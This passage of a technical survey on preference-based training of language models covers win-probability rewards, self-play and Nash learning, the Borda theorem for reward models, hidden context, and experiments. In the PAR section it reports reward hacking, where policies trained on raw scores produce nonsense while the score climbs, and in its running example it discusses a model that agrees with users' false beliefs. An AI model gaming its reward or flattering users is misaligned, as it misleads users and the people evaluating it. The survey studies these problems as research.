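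Methods such as IPO can train on the answer pairs already in the dataset, without generating new answers for comparison. But the reward then measures how well an answer does against whatever mixture of model and human answers the dataset contains. This mixture can vary from prompt to prompt, so a reward of 0.8 may reflect a good answer to one prompt and weak comparison answers on another. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* gives the risk of a policy fitting this mixture too closely as one reason to let the comparison answers change during training.

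**One written answer.** If an expert writes a single comparison answer, scoring each new answer takes only one comparison, but the reward then depends on what the expert wrote. In the running example, training favors the agreement if the expert writes an exemplary correction, but favors the correction if the expert writes a hedge.

A single opponent can also make the reward coarse. Wang and colleagues note that when a judge writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, the probability attached to the verdict often ends up close to 0 or 1. The reward from one opponent then has only two likely values, while counting wins against n opponents allows n + 1 values.

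When the comparison answers come from the current policy, the policy writes several answers to a prompt, and each answer's reward is the share of the others that it beats. The comparison answers stay about as good as the answers being scored, so saturation is much less of a problem. However, the average reward is always 0.5, even as the answers improve, so developers need another measure of progress, such as a win rate against a fixed model.

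### What happens when the policy is its own opponent

When the current policy supplies the opponents, every update changes the reward. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, analyze a simple update for this setting:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) exp(η r_{π_t}(y)),

where r_{π_t}(y) is the probability that y beats an answer from the current policy and η is the step size. Suppose the running example starts with equal shares and η is 1. At first, the correction has the highest reward and gains the most. But the hedge loses ground with each update, and after four updates it makes up less than a quarter of the answers. The agreement now has the highest reward. After eight updates it is the most common answer, and eventually the model gives almost nothing else.

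A KL penalty stops this process partway. With τ = 0.1, the policy settles at 38.3% corrections, 48.1% agreements and 13.6% hedges, whereas the correction ranked first against a fixed, equal mixture of opponents.

### The minimax winner

Without a penalty, this kind of training aims at the *minimax winner*, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Formally, it is a policy that achieves

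max_π min_{π′} P(π ≻ π′).

One player chooses π to maximize its win rate against π′, and the other chooses π′ to minimize that rate. Von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees a solution if policies can randomize. *Direct Nash Optimization* (2024) also calls this solution a "von Neumann winner", and Halpern and colleagues use the older term "maximal lottery". In the running example, the minimax winner always gives the agreement, the majority's favorite.

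Munos and colleagues call their version *Nash learning from human feedback*, because the solution is a Nash equilibrium: neither player can do better by changing its policy alone. They first train a preference model and then seek the equilibrium of a game in which each player also pays a KL penalty for moving away from π_ref. This equilibrium is unique. It satisfies the usual formula for the best policy, with the policy itself in the role of μ:

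π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(r_{π*}(y)/τ).

The minimax winner is most distinctive when preferences form a cycle. In one of Munos and colleagues' examples, 20% of raters always choose answer A over B, 40% always choose B over C, and 40% always choose C over A. Each group chooses at random on the other two pairs. Overall, A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 70%, and C beats A 70%.

Against equal numbers of each answer, the rewards are 0.467 for A, 0.533 for B and 0.500 for C. Without a penalty, training on these fixed rewards produces a policy that always gives B, although 60% of raters prefer A to B. The minimax winner gives A 40% of the time, B 40% and C 20%. Against that mixture, each answer wins exactly half the time:

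- **A:** 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.5
- **B:** 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.5
- **C:** 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5

So no rival policy can beat the mixture more than half the time. Swamy and colleagues use preferences like these to prove that ordinary RLHF and DPO can fail to find the minimax winner. If the three answers start out equally likely, a fixed reward can favor one answer, favor two equally or treat all three alike, but none of these gives a 40–40–20 split.

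### Why one policy is enough

The definition involves two players, but Swamy and colleagues prove that one model can play both roles. Two copies that start from the same policy and follow the same learning rule face the same opponent and receive the same rewards, so they make the same updates and the second copy is unnecessary. Using one model avoids training two against each other, which is often unstable and requires memory for both.

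The proof requires a learning rule with *no regret*. This means that over T rounds, the total reward falls short of what the best fixed policy would have earned by at most Reg(T), and Reg(T)/T shrinks to zero as T grows. The exponential update above qualifies with a suitable step size. A short argument then shows why self-play works. Let q be any rival policy:

1. The learner plays itself, so its average reward is 0.5 in every round.
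2. By the no-regret property, q's average win rate against the learner's successive versions is at most 0.5 + Reg(T)/T.
3. This average equals q's win rate against an equal mixture of all T versions.

So no rival beats the mixture by more than Reg(T)/T, which becomes as small as desired with enough training.

The guarantee covers the mixture of all versions of the policy and may not hold for the last one. In the three-way cycle, A becomes more rewarding when the policy mostly gives B, C when it mostly gives A, and B when it mostly gives C. The policy can keep circling while its average approaches the 40–40–20 split. Balduzzi and colleagues warn that in games with this pattern, beating the latest opponent doesn't ensure progress against earlier ones.

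Using the mixture directly would mean storing every version of a language model and picking one at random for each prompt. Munos and colleagues avoid this with the Nash-MD algorithm, in which the opponent is a blend of the current and initial policies. They prove that the last version converges to the equilibrium of the game with KL penalties. The proof assumes that the probability of each answer can be adjusted separately, which isn't true of a neural network.

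### The case for a moving opponent

With a moving opponent, developers don't have to pick a fixed μ or assume that one score explains all preferences. The resulting policy can also be less sensitive to small changes in the population of raters. Suppose the group that always prefers A to B grows from slightly less than a third of raters to slightly more, while the other two groups stay equal in size. A policy trained on a Bradley-Terry reward without a penalty then switches from always giving B to always giving A, while the minimax winner changes only slightly.

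The strongest theoretical argument is about the average value users get from the policy. Gölz and colleagues model users who make noisy comparisons, where σ(β) is the chance that a user picks an answer they value at 1 over one they value at 0. They prove that Nash learning achieves the best guarantee any method can, which for large β is about 2/β of the highest possible average value. A Bradley-Terry reward without a KL penalty can achieve as little as about 1/β of that value. With the penalty, the guarantee for RLHF and DPO can shrink exponentially with β or disappear, depending on which pairs raters compare. Nash learning keeps its guarantee when compared with policies that stay equally close to π_ref.

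These are worst-case results, so they don't show which method would do better for a typical population. They also assume that users tend to choose the answers they value more. If raters systematically reward flattery or confidence, the guarantee applies to the wrong quantity. In the running example, the minimax winner always endorses the false belief because 55% of raters prefer that answer to the correction.

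Self-play can be fast when there is no cycle. Swamy and colleagues prove that if one policy beats all the others by a clear margin, the error shrinks roughly as 1/T rather than the usual 1/√T. The simplest version of this result also requires that no other pair of policies has a larger margin. The running example fails this requirement because the correction beats the hedge by more than the agreement beats either of them.

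### The case against

The main practical objection is that the opponent changes during training, so an update that raises the reward against the current policy may not help against later ones, and the reward doesn't measure overall progress. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, add that standard reinforcement learning algorithms are hard to run stably on large language models. They instead train each new version to match a target based on the previous version's estimated win probabilities. Zhang and Ranganath found that difficulty of optimization mattered more than the choice of objective even with a fixed opponent, so it is a serious concern here.

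Self-play can also exploit mistakes in the preference model. As the policy changes, it may produce answers unlike any in the training data, and the preference model then has to compare two unfamiliar answers. *RSPO* (Tang, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) notes that many self-play methods have no explicit penalty for moving away from the reference policy, which makes this problem worse. It shows that, under idealized conditions, a suitable penalty also makes the last version of the policy converge to an equilibrium.

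There are also options between a fixed opponent and full self-play. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* describes a version of Nash-MD with a setting that runs from 0, where the current policy supplies all the opponents, to 1, where they all come from the policy that generated the data. Intermediate values keep the opponents closer to the answers the preference model was trained on, while still letting them improve during training. Different settings can lead to different policies, so the developer again has to choose a comparison distribution.

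## Theory: the comparison answers hidden inside an ordinary reward model

A developer who trains an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model doesn't knowingly choose a comparison distribution, but the scores still depend on which answers raters compared, unless preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the scores rank answers by their average probability of winning against the answers in the training pool. This is the same ranking that a win-probability reward gives with the training pool as μ.

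### The Borda theorem

Let D be the distribution that supplied the training answers, and suppose that both answers in each pair come independently from D. An answer's *Borda score* is its win-probability reward with D in the role of μ:

Borda(y) = E_{z∼D}[P(y ≻ z)].

The name comes from Jean-Charles de Borda, an eighteenth-century French mathematician whose voting rule gives a candidate one point for each rival that a voter ranks below it.

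Halpern and colleagues set out the proof for an idealized case, in which the true preference probabilities are available and the model can give each answer any score, independently of the others. For a single prompt, training then minimizes

L(r) = −E_{y,z∼D}[P(y ≻ z) log σ(r(y) − r(z))].

1. Raising r(y) slightly changes the loss at the rate D(y) · E_{z∼D}[σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y ≻ z)], which is the predicted win rate of y minus its true win rate, times how often y appears.
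2. At the best-fitting scores r*, this rate must be zero for every answer in the pool. So Borda(y) = E_{z∼D}[σ(r*(y) − r*(z))].
3. Let f(t) = E_{z∼D}[σ(t − r*(z))]. This function is the same for every answer, and it always rises with t. Since Borda(y) = f(r*(y)), an answer with a higher Borda score has a higher fitted score, and vice versa.

No step requires the Bradley-Terry model to be true. The equation in step 2 dates to 1929, when the mathematician Ernst Zermelo published a method for ranking tournament players, but he and several later authors assumed that the model held. Halpern and colleagues credit a 2009 paper by Anderson and colleagues with a theorem close to the general one, and *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) restated it for RLHF.

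In the running example, with corrections, agreements and hedges equally common in the training pool, the Borda scores equal the earlier rewards of 0.550, 0.533 and 0.417. The fitted scores are about 0.20 for the correction, 0.14 for the agreement and −0.34 for the hedge. They imply these win rates:

| Comparison | Raters' choices | Fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| Correction over agreement | 45% | 52% |
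| Correction over hedge | 70% | 63% |
| Agreement over hedge | 55% | 62% |

The model's win rate for every pair is off by about 7 percentage points, and it reverses the direct comparison between the correction and the agreement. More data wouldn't help, because these scores are already the best fit to unlimited data. But the errors cancel for each answer, which is all that step 2 requires. For example, the correction's two win rates add up to 115% in both columns.

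The fitted scores, like log-odds rewards, need τ = 0.4 to produce almost the same policy as the win-probability reward does at τ = 0.1.

With a training pool of 60% corrections, 20% agreements and 20% hedges, the agreement has the highest Borda score, so the reward model ranks it first, even though the raters and their preferences haven't changed.

If the Bradley-Terry model were true, the pool of comparison answers would change the best-fitting scores by at most a constant. Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) prove this in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* for any way of sampling pairs that gives every pair some chance of appearing. They also trained a small neural network on 32,768 comparisons simulated from the model, and it closely recovered the scores used to generate them.

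### What the theorem takes for granted

When one answer always wins, no best fit exists, so developers usually add a penalty on large scores. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) shows that with such a penalty, an answer's true average win rate equals the model's prediction plus a term proportional to the answer's score. The model's scores still rank answers in the same order as Borda scores, but the model slightly underestimates the win rates of answers with positive scores and overestimates those of answers with negative scores.

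As in the derivation of the IPO loss, the two answers in a pair must also be drawn independently from the same pool. Otherwise, different answers can be compared against different opponents. A model with free scores still reproduces each answer's average win rate against the opponents it was compared with. But f in step 3 is no longer the same for every answer, so the scores may not follow the Borda ranking for any single D.

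The least realistic assumption is that each answer's score can be set independently of the others. Procaccia and colleagues point out that a language model's answer typically appears in only one comparison, so a reward model has to generalize from other answers through shared parameters. The resulting scores can violate even the most basic property of the Borda ranking, which is that if everyone prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer scores higher.

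Suppose a reward model's score is a constant times the number of sentences in an answer. Every rater prefers a one-sentence answer to a two-sentence answer, but prefers an eleven-sentence answer to both. The two comparisons with the longest answer have length differences of 10 and 9 sentences, so they outweigh the other comparison in the fit and make the constant positive. The model then scores the two-sentence answer above the one-sentence answer, even though every rater preferred the shorter one.

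Halpern and colleagues describe a general theorem of this kind for scores that are linear in an answer's features, and they report that later work extended it to richer models. The linear theorem comes from *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024), which also states that no linear reward-learning rule can reproduce the Borda ranking in general. A large network is far more flexible than a linear model, so the Borda theorem is best read as a description of the goal of training. It doesn't guarantee how a real reward model will rank two particular answers.

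### Turning scores back into win probabilities

Preference as Reward averages σ(r(y) − r(z)) over comparison answers z. By step 2, this average recovers the true average win probability if the comparison answers come from the training pool, even though the individual probabilities may all be wrong. Other comparison answers don't guarantee this. Each cell of the table lists the rewards for the correction, the agreement and the hedge in the running example, with scores fitted to an equal mixture.

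| Comparison answers | True rewards | Rewards from fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| One third of each | 0.550 / 0.533 / 0.417 | 0.550 / 0.533 / 0.417 |
| 60% corrections, 20% agreements, 20% hedges | 0.530 / 0.540 / 0.370 | 0.530 / 0.513 / 0.397 |
| Only corrections | 0.500 / 0.550 / 0.300 | 0.500 / 0.483 / 0.367 |
| Only hedges | 0.700 / 0.550 / 0.500 | 0.633 / 0.617 / 0.500 |

In the second and third rows, the agreement has the highest true reward, but the fitted scores rank the correction first. Swapping in new comparison answers at this stage changes the gaps between rewards but not the ranking, because win probabilities computed from scores rank answers the same way against any opponents. The old training pool set that ranking, and to change it a developer needs either new training data or a preference model that takes both answers as input.

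The same problem can arise without anyone deciding to change μ. If the policy generates the comparison answers, they gradually stop resembling the pool for which the averages were correct.

### Hidden context

Real preferences can depart from Bradley-Terry simply because the data pool judgments that differ due to factors that aren't inputs to the reward model. Siththaranjan and colleagues call these factors *hidden context*. They include, most obviously, the rater's identity, but also the instructions the rater was following, the date, and passing errors of judgment. Anthropic's early comparison data, for example, combine judgments of which answer is more helpful with judgments of which is less harmful, and the input to a reward model trained on both doesn't indicate which question the rater was answering.

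The paper's main example is an assistant that helps high school students apply to college. The company asks users whether they want to see information about Pell Grants, a US aid program for low-income students. Most users have high incomes and would rather see something else, so training teaches the assistant to mention the grants less. The majority gains slightly, while low-income students may lose information they need to afford college.

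Suppose that 80% of users have high incomes, and that mentioning the grants is worth −1 to them and 10 to everyone else. Mentioning the grants is then better on average than leaving them out, with an average value of 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2. But the answer that leaves them out wins 80% of comparisons, so the reward model ranks that answer higher.

The reward model can also rank an answer first when another answer has a higher average value and is preferred by a majority. In another of the paper's examples, answer A is worth 10 to 60% of raters and nothing to the rest, B is worth 3 to 90% and 1 to the rest, and C is worth 2 to everyone. A has the highest average value (6, against 2.8 for B and 2 for C), and 60% of raters prefer it to each of the others. But B has the highest Borda score, 0.60 against 0.57 for A, because it beats C 90% of the time, so the reward model ranks B first.

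Siththaranjan and colleagues explain the difference by showing that an answer's Borda score equals its average percentile across raters. An answer's percentile for one rater is the share of the pool that the rater values less than that answer, counting ties as half. Percentiles preserve the order of a rater's preferences but mostly discard their strength. This harms the low-income students, but it also limits the influence of people with extreme views. The paper warns that catering to such people could be dangerous.

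A simulation in the same paper shows how large the effect can be. Answers are numbers from 0 to 1. An answer below 0.8 is worth its own number to every rater, while an answer a of 0.8 or more is worth 2a to half of the raters and nothing to the other half. Every answer's average value therefore equals its number, so 1 is the best answer. But its Borda score is 0.55, the same as 0.45's, while answers just below 0.8 score almost 0.9. A trained model's scores closely followed the Borda curve.

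Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Borda and average value give the same ranking if hidden context acts like random noise that is independent across answers and has the same distribution for each, under a mild condition on that distribution. Careless clicking might fit this description, but differences in what people need usually won't, since they affect some answers much more than others.

Where the two disagree, no other way of processing the comparisons can reliably recover the average value. Suppose answer A is worth 0 to everyone. In one population, B is worth 3 to half of the raters and −1 to the rest. In another, B is worth 1 to half and −3 to the rest. Raters split evenly between A and B in both populations, although B is better than A on average in the first and worse in the second. Procaccia and colleagues show that the error can be arbitrarily large even if every rater follows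 a personal Bradley-Terry model. If a group of raters already picks an answer nearly every time, the data would barely change if they cared ten times as much about it.

It may still be possible to detect hidden context. Siththaranjan and colleagues train models that return a distribution of scores for each answer instead of one number, then calculate what share of the variation in scores the answers explain. In one version, this share was 0.89 for helpfulness labels alone, 0.77 for harmlessness labels alone and 0.53 for the two combined. The prompt often gave away which goal the rater was using, so the researchers made the mixture harder to spot by having GPT-3.5 relabel half of the data for the opposite goal.

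### Compromise winners and tactical raters

Because the fitted scores follow the Borda ranking, results about the Borda voting rule also apply to reward models. The rule tends to favor an answer that nearly everyone finds acceptable over one that a narrow majority prefers. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example in which five people rank three colors. Two people rank them red, green, blue, and the other three rank them blue, red, green. A color gets one point each time a person ranks it above another color, so red gets 7 points, blue 6 and green 2. Red wins, although three of the five people prefer blue.

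*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that this may be one reason trained models can feel like "the safe average", apart from any deliberate safety training. That is plausible, but the theorem doesn't prove it. Raters' preference for cautious answers could produce the same blandness under any voting rule.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also point out that raters can have an incentive to misreport their preferences. In the color example, suppose two of the three blue supporters pretend to prefer green to red. Red then loses two votes against green and drops to 5 points, and blue wins with 6. In RLHF, a rater could do this by voting against a popular rival whenever it appears beside a weak answer. The rater would need some idea of how other people will vote, and the paper doesn't test whether raters use this tactic. Paid labelers may not care enough about the outcome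 to bother, but organized users of a product that trains on their feedback might.

### Near-duplicate answers

Language models often write the same answer in several ways, and each version counts as a separate opponent in the Borda score. In the running example, adding two paraphrases of the correction to a pool of one correction, one agreement and one hedge makes the pool 60% corrections, 20% agreements and 20% hedges. As shown above, the reward model then ranks the agreement first. The correction loses first place because its paraphrases reduce the share of hedges, which it beats easily.

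Voting theorists call such copies *clones*. Procaccia and colleagues call a reward-learning method *robust to approximate clones* if a near-copy of an answer gets nearly the same score as the original and adding it barely changes the scores of the existing answers. They prove that the ordinary method fails this test, even for exact copies. In their example, A beats B 64% of the time, B beats C 64% and C beats A 55%. A has the highest Borda score and C the lowest. Adding a copy of C puts B first, because B does better than A against C.

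Their repair weights each answer by how much of the space of possible answers it represents. A language model maps the answers to points in a space, with similar texts close together. An answer's weight is the share of the space closer to it than to any other answer in the pool. The training loss multiplies each comparison by the weights of both answers and weights the penalty on large scores in the same way.

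In one example, three answers at corners of a square, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the third at (0.9, 1) reduces the original's weight to 0.025 and gives the copy 0.395, so their combined weight is 0.42, not much more than the original had alone. If raters' preferences change smoothly across the space, this is enough to make the method robust.

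The weighted model ranks answers by their weighted average win rate, so the repair replaces one comparison distribution with another. μ now reflects how much of the space each answer covers instead of how often each kind of answer appeared in the data. Halpern and colleagues stress that the result still depends on how the developer represents answers, measures distance and draws the boundaries of the space. In the running example, the ranking still depends on whether hedges have more than a quarter of the total weight, and the method does not determine whether they should.

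Procaccia and colleagues tested the repair on the prompt "Describe Paris". GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers and played three types of rater, who placed different weight on food, art and romance. With the ordinary method, descriptions focused on romance had the highest average reward in the original data, but those focused on art overtook them after the researchers added near-copies. With the weighted method, the averages stayed roughly the same. They say that real answers to this prompt may not divide so neatly into topics, and that how often near-copies cause trouble in practice is unknown.

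Switching to the minimax winner helps only partly. Halpern and colleagues note that exact copies don't affect it, but a near-copy can, however close it is to the original.

### Majority-vote labels

When several raters judge the same pair, developers often keep only the majority's choice and treat the other votes as noise. This changes the voting rule. With very large panels, the answer the majority prefers is certain to be recorded as the winner, so an answer's Borda score depends only on how many opponents it beats by majority. Ranking answers by that number is *Copeland's rule*.

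In the running example, a reward model trained on these labels gives the top rank to the agreement, the majority's favorite, while one trained on the individual votes gives it to the correction.

The effect is much weaker with small panels. With three raters per pair and a new panel for each comparison, the majority chooses the correction over the agreement 43% of the time and over the hedge 78% of the time. The correction still has a higher Borda score than the agreement, 0.570 against 0.550. The agreement scores higher only when panels reach 15 raters.

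*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result by Xiao and colleagues that seems to conflict with the Borda theorem. They show that if a single rater labels each comparison, RLHF respects pairwise majorities and ranks an answer first if it beats every other by majority. The two results are compatible if "majority" refers to the recorded labels, because the only label for a comparison is also the majority label. That label may not match the population's majority preference. In the running example, a randomly chosen rater disagrees with the population's majority 45% of the time when comparing the correction with the agreement.

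The names of these rules can also cause confusion. Swamy and colleagues liken training a reward model to finding a "Copeland winner", which they define as the option with the largest row sum in a table of preferences with entries 2P − 1. In their illustration, every entry is 1, 0 or −1, so the option with the largest row sum is the Copeland winner. With intermediate probabilities, the row sums give the Borda ranking instead. In the running example, the sums are 0.3 for the correction, 0.2 for the agreement and −0.5 for the hedge, so their definition picks the correction, while Copeland's rule picks the agreement.

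Developers can also choose the voting rule through the training loss. *Differential Voting* (2026) studies losses designed to approximate Copeland's rule or Kemeny's rule, which picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest individual votes. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a preference model's pairwise probabilities can be used to compute both the Borda and Copeland rankings, so a developer can train the model once and decide afterwards how much a wide margin of victory should count.

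## Training experiments with win-probability rewards

Experiments that replace an ordinary reward with a win probability usually change other things too, such as the scale of the reward, the judge or the training algorithm. Any of these can affect the trained model's quality, so tests that change one component at a time are often more informative than the main results. Most researchers evaluate the trained model with another AI model, which may share the reward's biases.

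### Bounding an ordinary reward

In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) kept an ordinary reward model and changed only how training used its scores. Their reward, Preference as Reward (PAR), averages σ(r − r_ref) over reference answers written by the starting model, where r is the answer's score and r_ref is a reference answer's score.

The main experiment used Gemma2-2B, a small open model from Google, and about 33,000 examples from UltraFeedback, a dataset with preference labels from GPT-4. The researchers trained the policy for one pass through the data with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits the size of each update and uses a second network, the *critic*, to predict the reward from an incomplete answer. DeepSeek-V3 then judged the results on two benchmarks. AlpacaEval compares each answer with the starting model's and adjusts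 the win rate for length, while MT-Bench grades conversations out of 10.

| Reward | Length-controlled win rate | MT-Bench | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50.0% | 4.6 | 899 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 1.9 | 2,008 |
| Raw score, standardized by running mean and deviation | 0.03% | 1.5 | 3,183 |
| Raw score, clipped to one deviation from the mean | 0.0% | 1.3 | 3,096 |
| Raw score, rescaled by running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 4.9 | 1,159 |
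| Score from five reward models with averaged weights | 60.7% | 4.7 | 1,073 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 4.8 | 1,556 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 5.1 | 1,207 |

During training on the raw score, the score kept rising while the win rate fell, and the answers became useless. When asked for slides about chip design in aerospace, one policy strung technical words together into nonsense. Another was asked to compare the price of a Caribbean trip with one to Las Vegas, and it praised Caribbean beaches at length without comparing any prices.

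The gap between 70.8% and 0.1% overstates the benefit of PAR, because a developer could have stopped training on the raw score before the collapse. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR does little to raise the win rate of the best saved version. Its main advantage is that the policy stays good for longer, so it matters less when training stops. When they trained for a second pass, the win rate stayed high with PAR but declined with min-max rescaling and with averaged reward models.

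### Scale, shape and comparison

Min-max rescaling recovered most of the lost performance without using any comparison answers. A small, bounded reward is easier for the critic to predict. A final reward between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 0.25, which is a simpler and more useful limit than the one Fu and colleagues prove for the variance of the critic's target. Their limit is 1/(1 − γ)², where γ determines how much later rewards count, and it equals a million at their setting of γ = 0.999.

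PAR also makes the KL penalty relatively stronger. The logistic function's slope is never more than one quarter, so PAR shrinks the gap between any two scores at least fourfold, while the penalty's coefficient stayed at 0.005. When the raw score was the reward, raising the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 also reduced reward hacking. The main comparison therefore doesn't show how PAR would do against a raw score with a well-chosen penalty.

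Even for PAR, a coefficient of 0.005 is extremely weak. At the theoretical optimum, training could multiply the odds between two answers by up to exp(200), or about 10⁸⁷. No real training run gets near such a policy, so the experiment shows how different rewards behave over a limited number of updates. That behavior may have little to do with the optimal policies the theory describes.

One test of what the reference answers contribute replaced σ(r − r_ref) with σ(r), which keeps the reward bounded but removes the comparison. This version did substantially worse than PAR. That makes sense because the zero point of a Bradley-Terry score can differ between prompts. For one prompt, most answers might score around 0, where σ is steep, and for another, around 6, where it is almost flat. Subtracting a reference score corrects for this difference.

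Training curves looked similar with anywhere from one to ten reference answers, so one was enough. This may be because changing the reference answers can't alter the ranking of the answers being judged when win probabilities come from single-answer scores. The result may therefore not carry over to judges that read both answers.

The *log-sigmoid reward* is log σ(r − r₀). Zihao Wang and colleagues introduced it in 2024 to combine several rewards. In Fu and colleagues' version, r₀ is the estimated 85th percentile of the reference scores, so the reward is the logarithm of the probability of beating a fairly good reference answer. For answers 4 points above r₀, it rises about as slowly as the plain sigmoid. But for answers 4 points below, its slope is 0.98, compared with 0.018 for the sigmoid. It also has no lower limit, so an answer 10 points below r₀ gets a reward of about −10, which could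 make the critic harder to train. The poor result may come from the lack of a lower limit, the relatively weaker KL penalty, or both.

GRPO gives a cleaner test of the reward's shape. It has no critic, and dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels any linear rescaling. Fu and colleagues ran this test on Anthropic's helpfulness data with GPT-5-nano as judge, and the benefit of PAR was smaller and less consistent than with PPO:

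- With Llama 3.1 8B, the win rate for the raw score fell from about 68% to 52% during training, while PAR ended near 62%. DPO reached about 74%.
- With Qwen3-4B, the raw score ended slightly ahead, at about 84% against 81%.
- With Gemma2-2B, both rewards were stable.

Under PPO on the same data, by contrast, the raw score drove Gemma2-9B's win rate to zero while PAR remained stable.

Consistent with this pattern, Zhang and Ranganath found that success in optimization mattered more than the choice of objective. Fu and colleagues found a very large effect, but mostly where an unbounded reward made training break down. Both results suggest that a win-probability reward often helps by making training easier, whether or not it better describes what people want.

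An AI judge can detect a collapse into nonsense, but it is less reliable for the difference between 67.0% and 70.8%, which could partly reflect the judge's own preferences. In the running example, a model that always agreed with the user's false belief would win 53.3% of comparisons against an equal mix of corrections, agreements and hedges, and a judge that shared the raters' preferences would count this as an improvement.

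Fu and colleagues checked GPT-5-nano's verdicts on 200 comparisons. Two of the researchers preferred the PAR policy's answer 70.0% and 71.5% of the time, close to the judge's 68.5%. But the check included no answers from policies trained with competing methods, so it can't show whether the judge treats PAR and those methods equally.

### The same scores, turned into win rates

The most direct test of the reward's form comes from image generation. In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained FLUX.1-dev, an open image model, to follow written prompts. The model generates eight images for each prompt, a judge compares them in pairs, and each image's reward is the share of the other seven that it beats. GRPO then standardizes these rewards within each group of eight.

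With ordinary scores as rewards, the images got worse as the scores rose. Training with the scoring model UnifiedReward made the images unnaturally dark, and training with another, HPSv2, made them oversaturated. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the standardization step, which turns trivial differences between similar images into strong training signals. They argue that win rates avoid the problem because they spread out between 0 and 1.

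That explanation is incomplete, because GRPO standardizes the win rates too. If the judge ranks eight images consistently, the best one is about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, however slight its lead. With raw scores, a single outlier can be 2.6 above. Win rates therefore limit the influence of outliers, but trivial differences still affect training.

The researchers also converted UnifiedReward's scores into win rates, counting the higher-scoring image as the winner of each comparison, to separate the effect of the reward's form from that of the judge's quality. The results below include two benchmarks of how well images match their prompts and an automatic rating of their appearance.

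| Reward | UniGenBench | GenEval | Aesthetic rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 61.30 | 62.92 | 6.13 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 67.28 | 6.31 |
| The same scores as win rates | 64.32 | 68.13 | 6.35 |
| Win rates from a pairwise judge | 69.46 | 70.53 | 6.52 |

Changing only the form of the reward added 0.70 points on UniGenBench, about an eighth of the total gain of 5.84 over raw scores. On GenEval, it added 0.85 of the 3.25 points gained. The rest of each gain came with the switch to the pairwise judge, UnifiedReward-Think. Since that judge is a different model, the experiment doesn't show how much of its advantage comes from comparing two images together.

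Wang and colleagues nevertheless call the relative form of the reward the key stabilizing factor, because sample images darkened much less when training used win rates derived from UnifiedReward's scores instead of the scores themselves. The benchmark scores don't measure darkening directly, so they neither confirm nor refute this claim. Using win rates can weaken the push towards darker images but can't reverse it, because the conversion keeps the scores in the same order. If UnifiedReward scores the darker of two otherwise equal images higher, that image still gets the higher win rate.

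The pairwise method was also robust to random errors. When the researchers reversed each verdict with a probability of 10%, its UniGenBench score fell only from 69.46 to 67.92. But these reversals were independent of the images, so they resemble the mistakes of careless raters, not the bias of a judge that reliably favors saturated colors.

The automatic evaluations can miss a bias of that kind. The researchers thought images from the HPSv2-trained model looked oversaturated, but the three quality measures not used in training all rated them above the starting model's images. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which graded UniGenBench, gave them lower scores for following the prompts. It agreed with the majority of human annotators on 83% of 400 checks, but each check covered only whether an image met one stated requirement.

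### Cyclic and noisy preferences

Simulated control tasks avoid the problem of a biased evaluator because the experimenter chooses the preferences and can check the result against them. Swamy and colleagues used such tasks to test their method, Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO), which rewards each attempt by its win rate against a queue of recent attempts, typically 10 to 100. Their baseline was a Bradley-Terry reward model that they kept updating with fresh comparisons. Both methods used the same reinforcement learning algorithm and policy networks, so they differed only in how each attempt got its reward.

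With three options and cyclic preferences, SPO almost exactly reproduced the minimax winner, the mixture of options that no rival beats more than half the time. The reward-model method typically settled on a single option. This matches the theory and held when the researchers changed the relative sizes of the groups behind the preferences.

A second cyclic task used a simulated four-legged robot on a flat surface. A final position lost to positions in the 45-degree slice ahead of it, and within a slice, positions farther from the center won. No direction is best under this rule, because another is always ahead of it. During training, the robot's final position repeatedly moved around a circle. The average over time was close to the expected solution, but the policy at any one moment was not. If a language model behaved this way, its final version would depend on when training stopped.

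When a true reward determined the preferences, SPO learned at least as efficiently as the reward-model method in most of the tasks. When the researchers randomly reversed some of the comparisons, SPO matched the reward-model method on some tasks and did noticeably worse on others. A reward model learns from many comparisons at once, which averages out some of the noise, while SPO used each noisy result directly. Swamy and colleagues suggest that a learned preference model could help, but they didn't test one.

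SPO also did better on a task where the goal was to earn as much reward as possible overall but only a limited amount in the last quarter of each attempt. The reward model had to add up a separate score for each moment, so it couldn't easily express a limit on part of the total. This is a weakness of that particular reward model, since a Bradley-Terry model that scored each attempt as a whole could have represented the rule.

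None of these experiments involved a language model. They show that self-play can handle cyclic preferences, but not how often people's preferences between written answers are cyclic. An answer to one prompt can't serve as an opponent for an answer to another, so training a language model requires new comparisons for every prompt instead of the efficient queue of past attempts used in these experiments.

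### Making do with fewer comparisons

Comparing every pair in a group of G answers takes G(G − 1)/2 calls to the judge, or 28 for a group of eight, while scoring the eight answers separately takes eight. Judges often favor an answer because of its position, so some developers show them each pair in both orders, which doubles the 28 calls to 56.

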